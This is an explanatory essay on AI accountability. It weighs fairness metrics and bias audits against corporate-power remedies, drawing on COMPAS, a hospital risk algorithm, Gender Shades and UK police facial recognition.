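# Should AI accountability target corporate power rather than fairness metrics and debiasing?

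## What do the two approaches to AI accountability ask for?

AI accountability is the question of who must answer for the harm that artificial intelligence systems do, and to whom. Companies sell software that ranks job applicants, sets prices, matches faces for the police and writes text, and the people affected often do not know that a program was involved. Researchers and campaigners have taken two approaches. The first is to measure whether a system treats groups of people unequally and try to correct any disparity. The second is to challenge the concentrated power of the companies, which its supporters see as the root of the harm, through worker organising, prohibitions, antitrust law and limits on data collection. The AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation founded in 2017, has argued for the second approach in two long reports. *Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West,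 2023) set out the programme, and *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) extended it.

### One hiring tool, two sets of questions

Suppose a vendor sells a program that scores job applications, and an employer interviews only the applicants who score above a cut-off. Of 1,000 men who apply, 300 get an interview, compared with 180 of 1,000 women. A fairness metric is a number that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups of people. One example is the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's, which here is 18 per cent to 30 per cent, or 0.6. Debiasing means changing the system's data, training or outputs to shrink such a gap. The vendor might add more records of successful women to the data from which the program learns, or adjust the scores afterwards.

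A bias audit checks whether the system treats groups unequally. The auditor can be the vendor's own staff (a first-party audit), a hired firm (second-party), or a journalist or academic with no contract (third-party). The choice of auditor matters because a hired firm has a client to keep and an outsider may have no access to the program's inner workings.

Accountability here means that those responsible for harm must answer to someone who can penalize them. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 doesn't achieve this unless rejected applicants can sue, a regulator can fine the vendor, or customers can stop buying. Any measure can therefore be judged by whether it finds harm, penalizes those responsible, and changes their conduct. An audit can find harm without doing the other two, and a fine can meet the first two tests without changing conduct if the vendor treats it as a business expense.

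Critics of company power ask how the vendor of the same program got its data, whose computers the program runs on, and whether an employer should be free to let software make this decision at all. The AI Now Institute lists automated hiring and firing among the uses that the law should ban. A ban that applies without case-by-case weighing is called a bright-line rule. A structural remedy, such as a break-up or a merger ban, changes what companies may own, collect, combine or sell. Neither depends on a fairness metric, so a ban on automated hiring would still apply even if the vendor fixed its program so that men and women succeeded at exactly the same rate.

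### From biased systems to the companies behind them

Early public debate focused on biased systems. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of risk scores in criminal sentencing, and in 2018 the Gender Shades project at the MIT Media Lab tested commercial face-analysis software. AI Now shared much of this outlook at the time. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers call for more accountability in AI systems*, AI Now's second annual report recommended that public agencies open their algorithmic systems to public auditing and testing, and that companies test their products for bias before release. But AI Now also wanted work on bias to go beyond a narrowly technical approach.

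By 2020 some researchers wanted to change the question. Pratyusha Kalluri's essay in *Nature* that July was titled "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power". The following spring, an article by Hao (2021) for a wider readership made the same demand in its headline, *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*. In 2022 Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald raised a related objection at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, the main venue for research on algorithmic fairness. According to the AI Now Institute, they complained that the field's methods leave no room to ask whether a system that worked perfectly would be just. Applied to the hiring program, their objection means asking whether what it does is just before asking how evenly it does it.

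### AI Now's argument

The 2023 report's case runs from three premises to a conclusion:

1. AI depends on data and computing power that a few firms control.
2. Those firms use their position to shape research and policy.
3. Audits check a product, leave the business model alone and put the work of finding harm on outsiders.
4. Therefore rules should bind the companies directly.

To support the opening premise, Kak and Myers West describe three advantages held by Big Tech, meaning the largest US technology companies, chiefly Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. The first is data, which these firms gather by tracking the behaviour of huge numbers of people and by buying other companies to track more. The second is compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Compute is expensive and gets cheaper with scale, so only a handful of firms run their own, and start-ups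 rent from them. Kak and Myers West call the start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", and cite Microsoft's threat to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers who were building rival AI products. The third advantage is geopolitical. Politicians who see American AI companies as assets in a race with China would rather boost them than restrain them. A law could in principle take away data or force a firm to share compute, but the geopolitical argument makes such a law harder to pass.

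The case against fairness work rests mostly on its premise about audits. The AI Now Institute objects that audits usually test technical performance outside the setting in which people encounter the system, and that companies can treat them as a routine business expense. There is no agreement on what an algorithmic audit should measure or which harms count, so auditors can choose the issues that threaten their clients least. Outsiders need time, money and the company's cooperation to conduct an audit. In August 2021, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.

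AI Now exempts inspections like the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms from much of this criticism, because the regulator was checking for a breach of a clearly stated legal standard and could use other evidence as well. So AI Now objects less to inspecting systems than to inspecting them without a clear rule to enforce. In terms of the three tests, it accepts that an audit can find harm but doubts that the audit leads to a cost or to changed conduct.

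Kak and Myers West draw four strategic priorities from this conclusion. First, companies should have to demonstrate that they are not doing harm, much as makers of food and medicine must, instead of leaving regulators and the public to find harm afterwards. Second, campaigners should stop treating privacy, competition and AI as separate subjects, because a measure in one can backfire in another. They argue that Google's Privacy Sandbox, for example, promised privacy while strengthening Google's ability to collect information and weakening its competitors. Third, campaigners should notice when industry has made a policy ineffective, and change their strategy. Fourth, they should use worker organising and shareholder pressure as well as legislation. One example of shareholder pressure is the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace's proposals to Microsoft on human rights and the sale of facial recognition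 to governments.

The AI Now Institute cites Washington State's facial recognition law as an example of a hollowed-out policy. By its account, technology companies facing growing calls for bans switched from resisting regulation to supporting a weak form of it. Many advocates in Washington wanted a ban on police use, but the law that passed, with Microsoft's support, required audits and stakeholder engagement instead. This is good evidence that a large company may prefer an audit requirement to a ban. The claim that audits displace bans also requires that legislators would have voted for the ban if the milder bill had not been available, which is harder to establish.

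### What the 2025 report adds

Brennan and colleagues widen the target from products to the industry. They ask whether OpenAI's power, tied as it is to Microsoft's, is good for society, and regard the usefulness of ChatGPT as the wrong thing to argue about. An auditor can test one chatbot or one hiring program, but no score for a single product measures the effects of a few firms supplying the infrastructure for most such products.

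The policy section of the report revives a "zero trust" agenda that the AI Now Institute drew up in 2023 with two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Accountable Tech. The agenda calls for enforcing existing laws vigorously, adopting bright-line rules that are easy to administer, and making companies prove at every stage of a system's life that it works as claimed and does no harm. One proposed rule would ban companies from using surveillance data to set individualized prices and wages. AI Now prefers such rules to audits partly because an audit regime needs a well-staffed regulator to be effective.

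A contribution by Andrea Dehlendorf, a senior fellow at AI Now, covers worker organising at far greater length than before. Her examples include the 2023 Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes and a dispute at the US health provider Kaiser Permanente. According to the nurses' union, nurses there stopped the rollout of a system that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed, and forced the company to set up an oversight committee. If this account is right, the nurses met all three tests without a formal audit: they found the harm at work, they had bargaining power, and the employer changed course.

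Dehlendorf's evidence is weaker in the technology sector, where corporate power is greatest. She concedes that union membership there is negligible and that nobody has seriously tried to organise the sector at scale. Her cases also do not always fit just one of the two approaches. In Pennsylvania a public-sector union negotiated a worker board to oversee the state's use of generative AI, and the AI Now Institute offers the agreement as a model. The agreement gives workers a say, but it also includes monitoring for disparate impacts on protected groups, which is fairness measurement.

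### Does company money steer research?

Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and compute rather than fundamental breakthroughs in technique. Academics who want to work on modern AI therefore depend on the companies that hold those resources, which gives the companies influence over what the public learns about their business. Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters.

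Some of the evidence is about institutional ties. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* highlights three from her essay: industry-sponsored doctoral programmes, company offices on campus, and a partnership between Amazon and the US National Science Foundation to define "fairness". The partnership is directly relevant to the dispute because it let Amazon help set the terms of research that might be used to judge the company.

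In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) examined whether computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ever received funding or similar awards from Big Tech. Of the 135 professors with at least one publication on the ethics of AI, 48 had, 35 had not, and 52 could not be determined. The often-repeated figure of 58 per cent is 48 out of the 83 whose funding was known. As a share of all 135 it is 36 per cent, and the true share could be anywhere from 36 to 74 per cent. Among all AI faculty at the four universities the comparable figure was 52 per cent, so those who wrote on ethics were not very different from their colleagues.

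These numbers don't show that money changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla say they are not suggesting conscious bias. They propose a subtler influence, in which repeated friendly contact makes a company's view of ethics seem natural. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers publish on the same question. Industry money can also do some good. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites earlier research in which industry-funded academics published more and reported that the funding let them study more novel topics. It also cites claims that corporate influence at FAccT had produced conflicts of interest in peer review.

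The evidence on compute is firmer, though it supports a narrower claim. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found that the widening gap in computing resources coincided with a shrinking share of academic-only teams in compute-intensive topics, especially foundation models (large general-purpose systems). Nur Ahmed, who studied the same trend, said many researchers he spoke to had abandoned lines of work because they could not compete. He was quoted in a *Financial Times* story excerpted in Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*. The compute gap steers research in a sense, because it affects who can build and study the largest models. It does less to explain why so many academics took up fairness metrics, because testing a hiring program takes very little compute.

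The best-known example of how AI companies treat critics is Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 after a dispute over her research. Fellow researchers said she was fired, while Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation (Fortune, 2020). One case cannot show how often companies silence researchers, but other employees may well have taken it as a warning.

### What the two sides disagree about

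Few people in this debate want only regulation or only better statistics. The AI Now Institute, for example, says third-party audits such as Gender Shades and "Machine Bias" played a pivotal part in rousing public advocacy, and it wants legal protection for the researchers who conduct them. In 2023 it recommended that governments stop treating audits as the "primary policy response to harmful AI". It would accept audits alongside clear standards and prohibitions, but it objects that legislators keep proposing them without the prohibitions.

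Many people who work on algorithmic accountability also want binding law. In *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, submitted to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, Oduro, Singh and Metcalf (2023) called for mandatory impact assessments, public documentation and means of redress, and for a statutory right to inspect systems and demand changes. An audit backed by such a right could have the consequences that AI Now finds missing. The Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, took a position between the two approaches. It expected audits and assessments to play a key role at first but judged them insufficient alone, quoting AI Now's warning in support.

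The remaining disagreements are over which work should take priority and whether work on fairness in fact crowds out work on power. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argued at FAccT itself that it does. They describe "decoys", debates that feel like holding companies to account while the companies and their financiers go on gathering money, infrastructure and influence. Their examples include arguments over what AI really is or how to make it safe, and regulation that concentrates on the technology. They prefer the EU's Digital Markets Act, which governs how dominant firms deal with others, to its AI Act. They call biased algorithms a reprehensible harm and say they do not wish to denigrate their colleagues' work, but they think fairness in a single dataset or outcome matters little compared with the inequality that the industry sustains.

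Vertesi and colleagues argue from social theory and historical parallels, and do not measure how much attention, money or legislative time has moved from one kind of work to the other. AI Now's own history suggests that audits can both help and hinder campaigns for prohibitions. Outside audits helped build the public concern that these campaigns draw on, but in Washington State an audit requirement gave legislators something short of a ban to pass.

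## What can a fairness metric show, and what does it miss?

A fairness metric shows whether a system treats groups differently in one respect, and a system that looks fair in one respect can look unfair in another. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants in the United States on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica's 2016 investigation found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races.

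### Three metrics that conflict

Suppose a program flags some defendants as high risk, and the court later learns who reoffended. Three common metrics compare how it treated two groups:

- **Statistical parity** holds if the program flags the same share of each group. The comparison of men's and women's interview rates in the hiring example was a test of this kind.
- **Equalized odds** holds if the program makes both kinds of mistake equally often in each group. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the program flags anyway. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it fails to flag.
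- **Equal predictive value** holds if a flag is equally reliable in each group. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

ProPublica had compared error rates and Northpointe had compared PPV. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two standards collide whenever one group reoffends more often than the other. Her argument rests on an identity that holds within any group:

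FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. The identity follows from counting the people in a group of N. The program correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N reoffenders. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that number by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the FPR.

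Take two groups of 400 with the same PPV and the same FNR:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 200 (50%) | 80 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged (FNR 25%) | 150 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged (PPV 75%) | 50 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 50 of 200 = 25% | 20 of 320 = 6.25% |
| Share of group flagged | 50% | 20% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Statistical parity fails as well. The program could equalize the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 80 people in group B instead of 20, but then only 60 of the 140 people flagged there would reoffend, lowering the PPV to 43 per cent. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program never flags anyone wrongly.

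In the Florida data on COMPAS, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the same share of defendants flagged as likely to reoffend had done so in each group, and COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the difference in reoffending rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. No adjustment to the program could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe.

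Choosing a metric is therefore a value judgment. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that mathematics can't settle the choice, because it depends on what each mistake does to people. If a résumé screen wrongly advances a candidate, the employer wastes an interview, but if it wrongly rejects one, that person loses the chance at the job. In a bail hearing, wrongly flagging a defendant as high-risk may keep that person in jail. Chouldechova thinks statistical parity suits hiring and admissions, where the law may call for similar selection rates across groups, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

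Even a well-chosen metric can mislead. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that a single number computed for a small group may be mostly noise, so an auditor could report bias that isn't there. A program can also favour a group on one feature and penalize it on another, so the two biases cancel and the total looks equal. Enforcing a metric does not always help the people it is meant to protect. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes cases where a fairness constraint leaves some subgroups significantly worse off.

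### What the critics say the numbers leave out

Some of the sharpest criticism of this work has come from FAccT itself. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as courts and workplaces, and that researchers miss it when they reduce a problem to a program's inputs and outputs. They call this an abstraction error. A vendor might guarantee that its risk score keeps racial disparity below some limit, but judges don't always follow such scores, and the guarantee fails if they depart from them more often for one group. The score may also change what judges care about, for example by giving them a number for dangerousness but none for the prospect of rehabilitation. Code that worked in one court may also not suit another, where people have different concerns about fairness.

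Better measurement could address part of this criticism, since an auditor can compare the judges' final decisions across groups as well as the scores. But better measurement can't address the last objection, that researchers who start from a piece of technology never get to ask whether anyone should build it.

Gansky and McDonald, in *CounterFAccTual* (2022), make the same point by asking about a system that works perfectly. They add that fairness researchers tend to assume that courts and complaint procedures work and will catch any remaining errors. In practice, people often don't know which system made a decision about them, and the documentation that researchers recommend is mostly written for those who build and run the systems.

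In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether, if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it would have been acceptable to jail people before trial for crimes they might commit. People have long debated this, and comparing groups can't resolve it. Hiring software raises the simpler question of whether it works at all. Statistical parity doesn't show this, because a program that scored applicants at random would satisfy it, apart from chance variation. When journalists tested Retorio, which assesses job candidates on video, it gave much higher scores to the same footage after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses.

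*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) examined how common these omissions were in 526 papers published between 2018 and 2021 at FAccT and at AIES, the other main conference on AI ethics. It found that 272 papers, or 52 per cent, dealt with a concrete application or an identifiable group of people. Forty per cent of the papers did not mention unequal effects on anyone, and another 31 per cent mentioned them only weakly. The share with no mention was 25 per cent at FAccT and 50 per cent at AIES. Both conferences improved over the period. Across the two, the share with no mention fell from 61 per cent in 2018 to 29 per cent in 2021, while the share that gave unequal effects substantial or central attention rose from 12 to 37 per cent.

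These counts support a complaint about abstraction better than one about power. Birhane and colleagues graded how seriously papers treated harm to particular groups, and a paper full of fairness metrics could score well. Their closer reading of papers that used ProPublica's COMPAS data is more informative. Many of those papers tried to make the predictions fairer without asking how policing shapes the record of who offends, or whether better predictions would help the affected communities. A separate four-year analysis of FAccT, quoted in *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023), found an outsized focus on quantitative fairness work, "displacing discussions about broader AI policy and governance".

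After working on fair rankings for several years, Mitra (2026) makes a similar criticism of a neighbouring field, search engine research, in *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*. One of Mitra's practical worries is that correcting for race or gender requires records of people's race and gender, which a government could use to target those people.

Many critics hope that affected people can supply what the metrics leave out. Birhane and colleagues want research on systems like COMPAS to centre on the communities they affect, and praise an auditing toolkit whose designers worked with community organisers. Gansky and McDonald also consider participation necessary, but say it must come with independent oversight and a way to obtain redress. The AI Now Institute is more doubtful, because consultation can add to the unpaid work of finding harm without giving anyone the power to stop it.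 The stakeholder engagement in Washington State's facial recognition law is one example.

### What measurement can do

If a patient suspects that a hospital passed her over for extra care because she is Black, someone has to compare her treatment with that of equally ill patients to find evidence of it. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* for a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs are applied to roughly 200 million people a year.

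The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3 per cent of risk scores qualified for the extra help automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. In a simulation that moved sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white ones until the gap in health closed, the Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

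The program did not use race as an input. Its bias came from predicting how much a patient would cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they faced more obstacles to getting care. An auditor who checked the cost predictions would have passed the program, since patients with the same score went on to cost about the same whatever their race. The disparity appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with health.

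Obermeyer's team then trained new versions of the program to predict different targets. When the target was cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group was Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions, 26.7 per cent was. The second version was less useful for controlling spending, because its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs instead of 16.5 per cent. But it did reduce the disparity, and the change depended on knowing what the program was built to predict, which vendors seldom reveal to outsiders. The team later worked with the developer on the problem, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. So the study found harm and gave the developer a way to change its conduct, but it relied on the developer's cooperation and imposed no penalty.

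Rediet Abebe and colleagues defended this use of measurement in their 2020 paper *Roles for Computing in Social Change*. They argued that computing can serve as a diagnostic, measuring a social problem precisely enough that people can see it and act on it. Narayanan quotes their line that it can also "foreground long-standing social problems in a new way". He accepts fairness metrics as diagnostics but rejects treating them as targets. He also credits the fairness movement with some changes in conduct. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener after it proved biased against women, and police in the UK altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He says such cases are few and none would have happened without public scrutiny or legal pressure.

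Legal pressure often starts with a fairness metric. US employment law recognises disparate impact, which means a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. Under a federal guideline, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it falls below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, so the 60 per cent ratio in the hiring example would count against the employer. But Selbst and colleagues stress that the ratio is only the first step. The employer can answer that the test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would work as well.

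*Mobley v. Workday* may extend that pressure to vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected every time. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. In May 2025 the same judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The judge has not decided whether the software discriminates. That will depend heavily on comparisons of how often it rejects older and younger people.

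The federal government has withdrawn from enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement the lowest possible priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Applicants may still sue, because an executive order can't repeal a statute, but they must now find the evidence and lawyers themselves.

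### Correcting a system from the outside

Many organisations that have to answer for a system's fairness can't change how it works. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues studied this problem in *Fairness Theatre* (2026), using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The college had bought software to predict which students would complete their programmes, so that advisors could contact those at risk. Its staff could adjust the predictions but not the model behind them. The researchers built a replica of the model and, working as if they couldn't change it either, applied six published methods for correcting unfair predictions after a model has made them.

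In their study, a "positive" is a prediction of success, so a false positive is a struggling student whom the software expects to succeed and whom no advisor contacts. The table gives the share of struggling students missed this way in a test set of 42,138 records, before and after each correction for residency.

| Correction | Domestic students missed | International students missed |
|---|---|---|
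| GetFair | 43.8% → 49.9% | 56.3% → 56.4% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 43.8% → 43.8% | 56.3% → 56.3% |
| Reject option | 43.8% → 38.4% | 56.3% → 58.2% |
| Modification with bias scores | 43.8% → 43.8% | 56.3% → 55.1% |
| Bias mitigation | 43.8% → 43.8% | 56.3% → 77.3% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 43.8% → 16.4% | 56.3% → 8.7% |

The bias mitigation method did the most harm here. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students, because its code treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students already received more predictions of success than domestic students (91.6 against 75.6 per cent), and the correction widened that gap. They gained on the metric, but it became harder for advisors to see which of them were struggling. The reject option method relied on the same assumption. It helped struggling domestic students slightly but also flagged more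 domestic students who were doing well.

Group-balanced conformal prediction seems to be the exception, since it missed far fewer struggling students in both groups, but it did so by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would need to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term, too many for the list to be useful.

The clearest case of what McConvey and colleagues call fairness theatre was their correction for gender. Modification with bias scores almost eliminated the gap between how often the software recognised successful women and successful men. But it did so by predicting success for nearly everybody, so it missed 83.7 per cent of struggling women, up from 56.1 per cent, and 73.4 per cent of struggling men, up from 40.6 per cent. A dashboard tracking only the gap among successful students would have shown an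 improvement. The test set also included just 42 students whose gender the college had recorded as unknown, and they fared badly under every method that did not distort the predictions for everyone else.

The study covers one college and simulates the limits that a vendor's contract would impose. McConvey and colleagues could not check whether their replica's predictions resembled those of the real system, and they don't expect the exact figures to hold elsewhere. The two misdirected corrections also depended on how they implemented the methods. When they set the reject option method to favour the group with fewer predictions of success, the gap between domestic and international students narrowed from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but the method then missed more struggling domestic students.

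Obermeyer and colleagues changed what the program predicts, which none of the six methods could do. A college would need rights over the model to make that change, and McConvey and colleagues recommend writing them into the contract: disclosure of the training data, regular audits, remedies when disparities pass an agreed limit, and permission to retrain. But they doubt that a single college could get such terms, because a few vendors dominate the market for educational software.

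## Do debiasing and bias audits restrain companies or help harmful systems spread?

A correction that improves only the reported fairness metrics can still help a vendor sell its software. Some critics object even to corrections that work. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein saw no reason to help make the technology work on Black faces when the police would use it against Black people. Objections like his often rest on the legitimation argument, the causal claim that fixing bias removes the main public objection to a system, and that governments and companies then deploy it more widely.

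The argument that debiasing and audits help harmful systems spread gains support if opponents stopped a system because of bias and its users then used a test to justify bringing it back. It loses support if the system spreads just as fast when the bias isn't fixed, or if an audit leads a company to withdraw a product. Both judgments involve some guesswork about what would have happened without the audit.

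### Gender Shades and the companies it named

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces in photographs as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist made the final skin-type classifications. The products' error rates were 6 to 12 per cent overall, at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men, and up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women.

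The companies received the results in December 2017, two months before the public learned their names. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
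| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months of seeing the results. The comparison can't prove that naming them caused the improvement, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos performed in 2017. But IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which suggests that public embarrassment over the harm it found led them to change their products without any help from a regulator.

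However, the improvement was limited to guessing someone's sex, while police want software that matches a face to a name. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 matching algorithms in 2019, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. To do better, IBM built a more diverse training set from Flickr photographs, but the people in them had never agreed to help train facial recognition.

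In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would leave the general-purpose facial recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until Congress regulated the technology. Campaigners had cited the Gender Shades audit when demanding such steps, so the audit helped restrict the technology, although the protests were probably the immediate cause. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft banned US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's withdrawal was less complete. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric matching platform for the British Home Office, saying that this was not the general-purpose technology it had given up. Police could also still buy from specialist suppliers such as NEC and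 Clearview AI, which had made no such promises.

### British police and the accuracy tests

Evidence from Britain gives the legitimation argument more support. Live facial recognition scans the faces of passers-by and compares them with a police watchlist. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because the force had not properly considered whether the technology might discriminate. NEC, the Japanese supplier, had refused to give the force details of the software.

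South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test their facial recognition software. In 2023, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference by race or sex if police counted two faces as a match only at a similarity score of 0.6 or more out of 1, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on 'improved' facial recognition*. At 0.58 and 0.56, the software falsely matched more Black people than white or Asian people. Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments* reported that South Wales Police responded that deployment "will now resume".

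This closely matches the sequence the critics describe, and use did grow. Police in England and Wales deployed live facial recognition 613 times between 2015 and September 2025, including 463 times in 2024 and 2025, according to *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025). But the test was not the only cause, since the Metropolitan Police scanned 144,366 people in six deployments in 2022, before the laboratory published its findings.

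A second police system fits the argument badly. Police also run retrospective searches, which use different software, from Cognitec, to compare an image of a suspect, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from the laboratory's tests that this software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, trace what happened next through internal police documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

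Some of the lost leads were probably correct, since a higher threshold removes true matches as well as false ones. But police should have welcomed a setting that reduced bias if bias had been the main obstacle to using the system. Instead they dropped the higher threshold and kept searching. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

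The public learned of the bias only in December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. It was 5.5 per cent for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people, according to Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, these rates apply at a lower match setting. The Home Office would not tell Wilding and Boffey which setting police were using. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

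The Home Office responded by buying another algorithm, from the French company Idemia. In the laboratory's tests it identified everyone correctly and made no false matches across a range of settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. But police images are often worse than test images. In November 2026 inspectors found officers searching with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence. The inspectors also reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, more than two years after police chiefs had learned of the problem.

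That same month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the new algorithm as "without bias" and said forces could adopt it from 2027. The department promised compulsory independent bias testing and a watchdog that could seek injunctions against forces that break the rules. It also cited an £11 million investment to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. Ministers are using accuracy tests to reassure the public while they expand the technology. Whether the tests also restrain the police will depend on the watchdog, which Parliament has yet to create.

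A bias finding can interrupt deployment, as happened in Essex. The county's police commissioned University of Cambridge academics to send 188 actors past live facial recognition cameras in Chelmsford. The cameras recognised about half of those on the watchlist and were significantly more likely to recognise Black participants, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. False matches were rare, but four of the six people wrongly identified were Black, in a sample that was only a quarter Black. The force paused its deployments, worked with the supplier on a software update and revised its procedures. By October 2026 its facial recognition vans were back in Basildon and Southend, according to Crow's Nest's *Suffolk Constabulary will deploy live…* (2026).

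### Harms that accuracy does not fix

Better software prevents some injustices. Wilding and Booth report that police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after a retrospective facial recognition search confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. In February 2024, live cameras near London Bridge mistook Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, for his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

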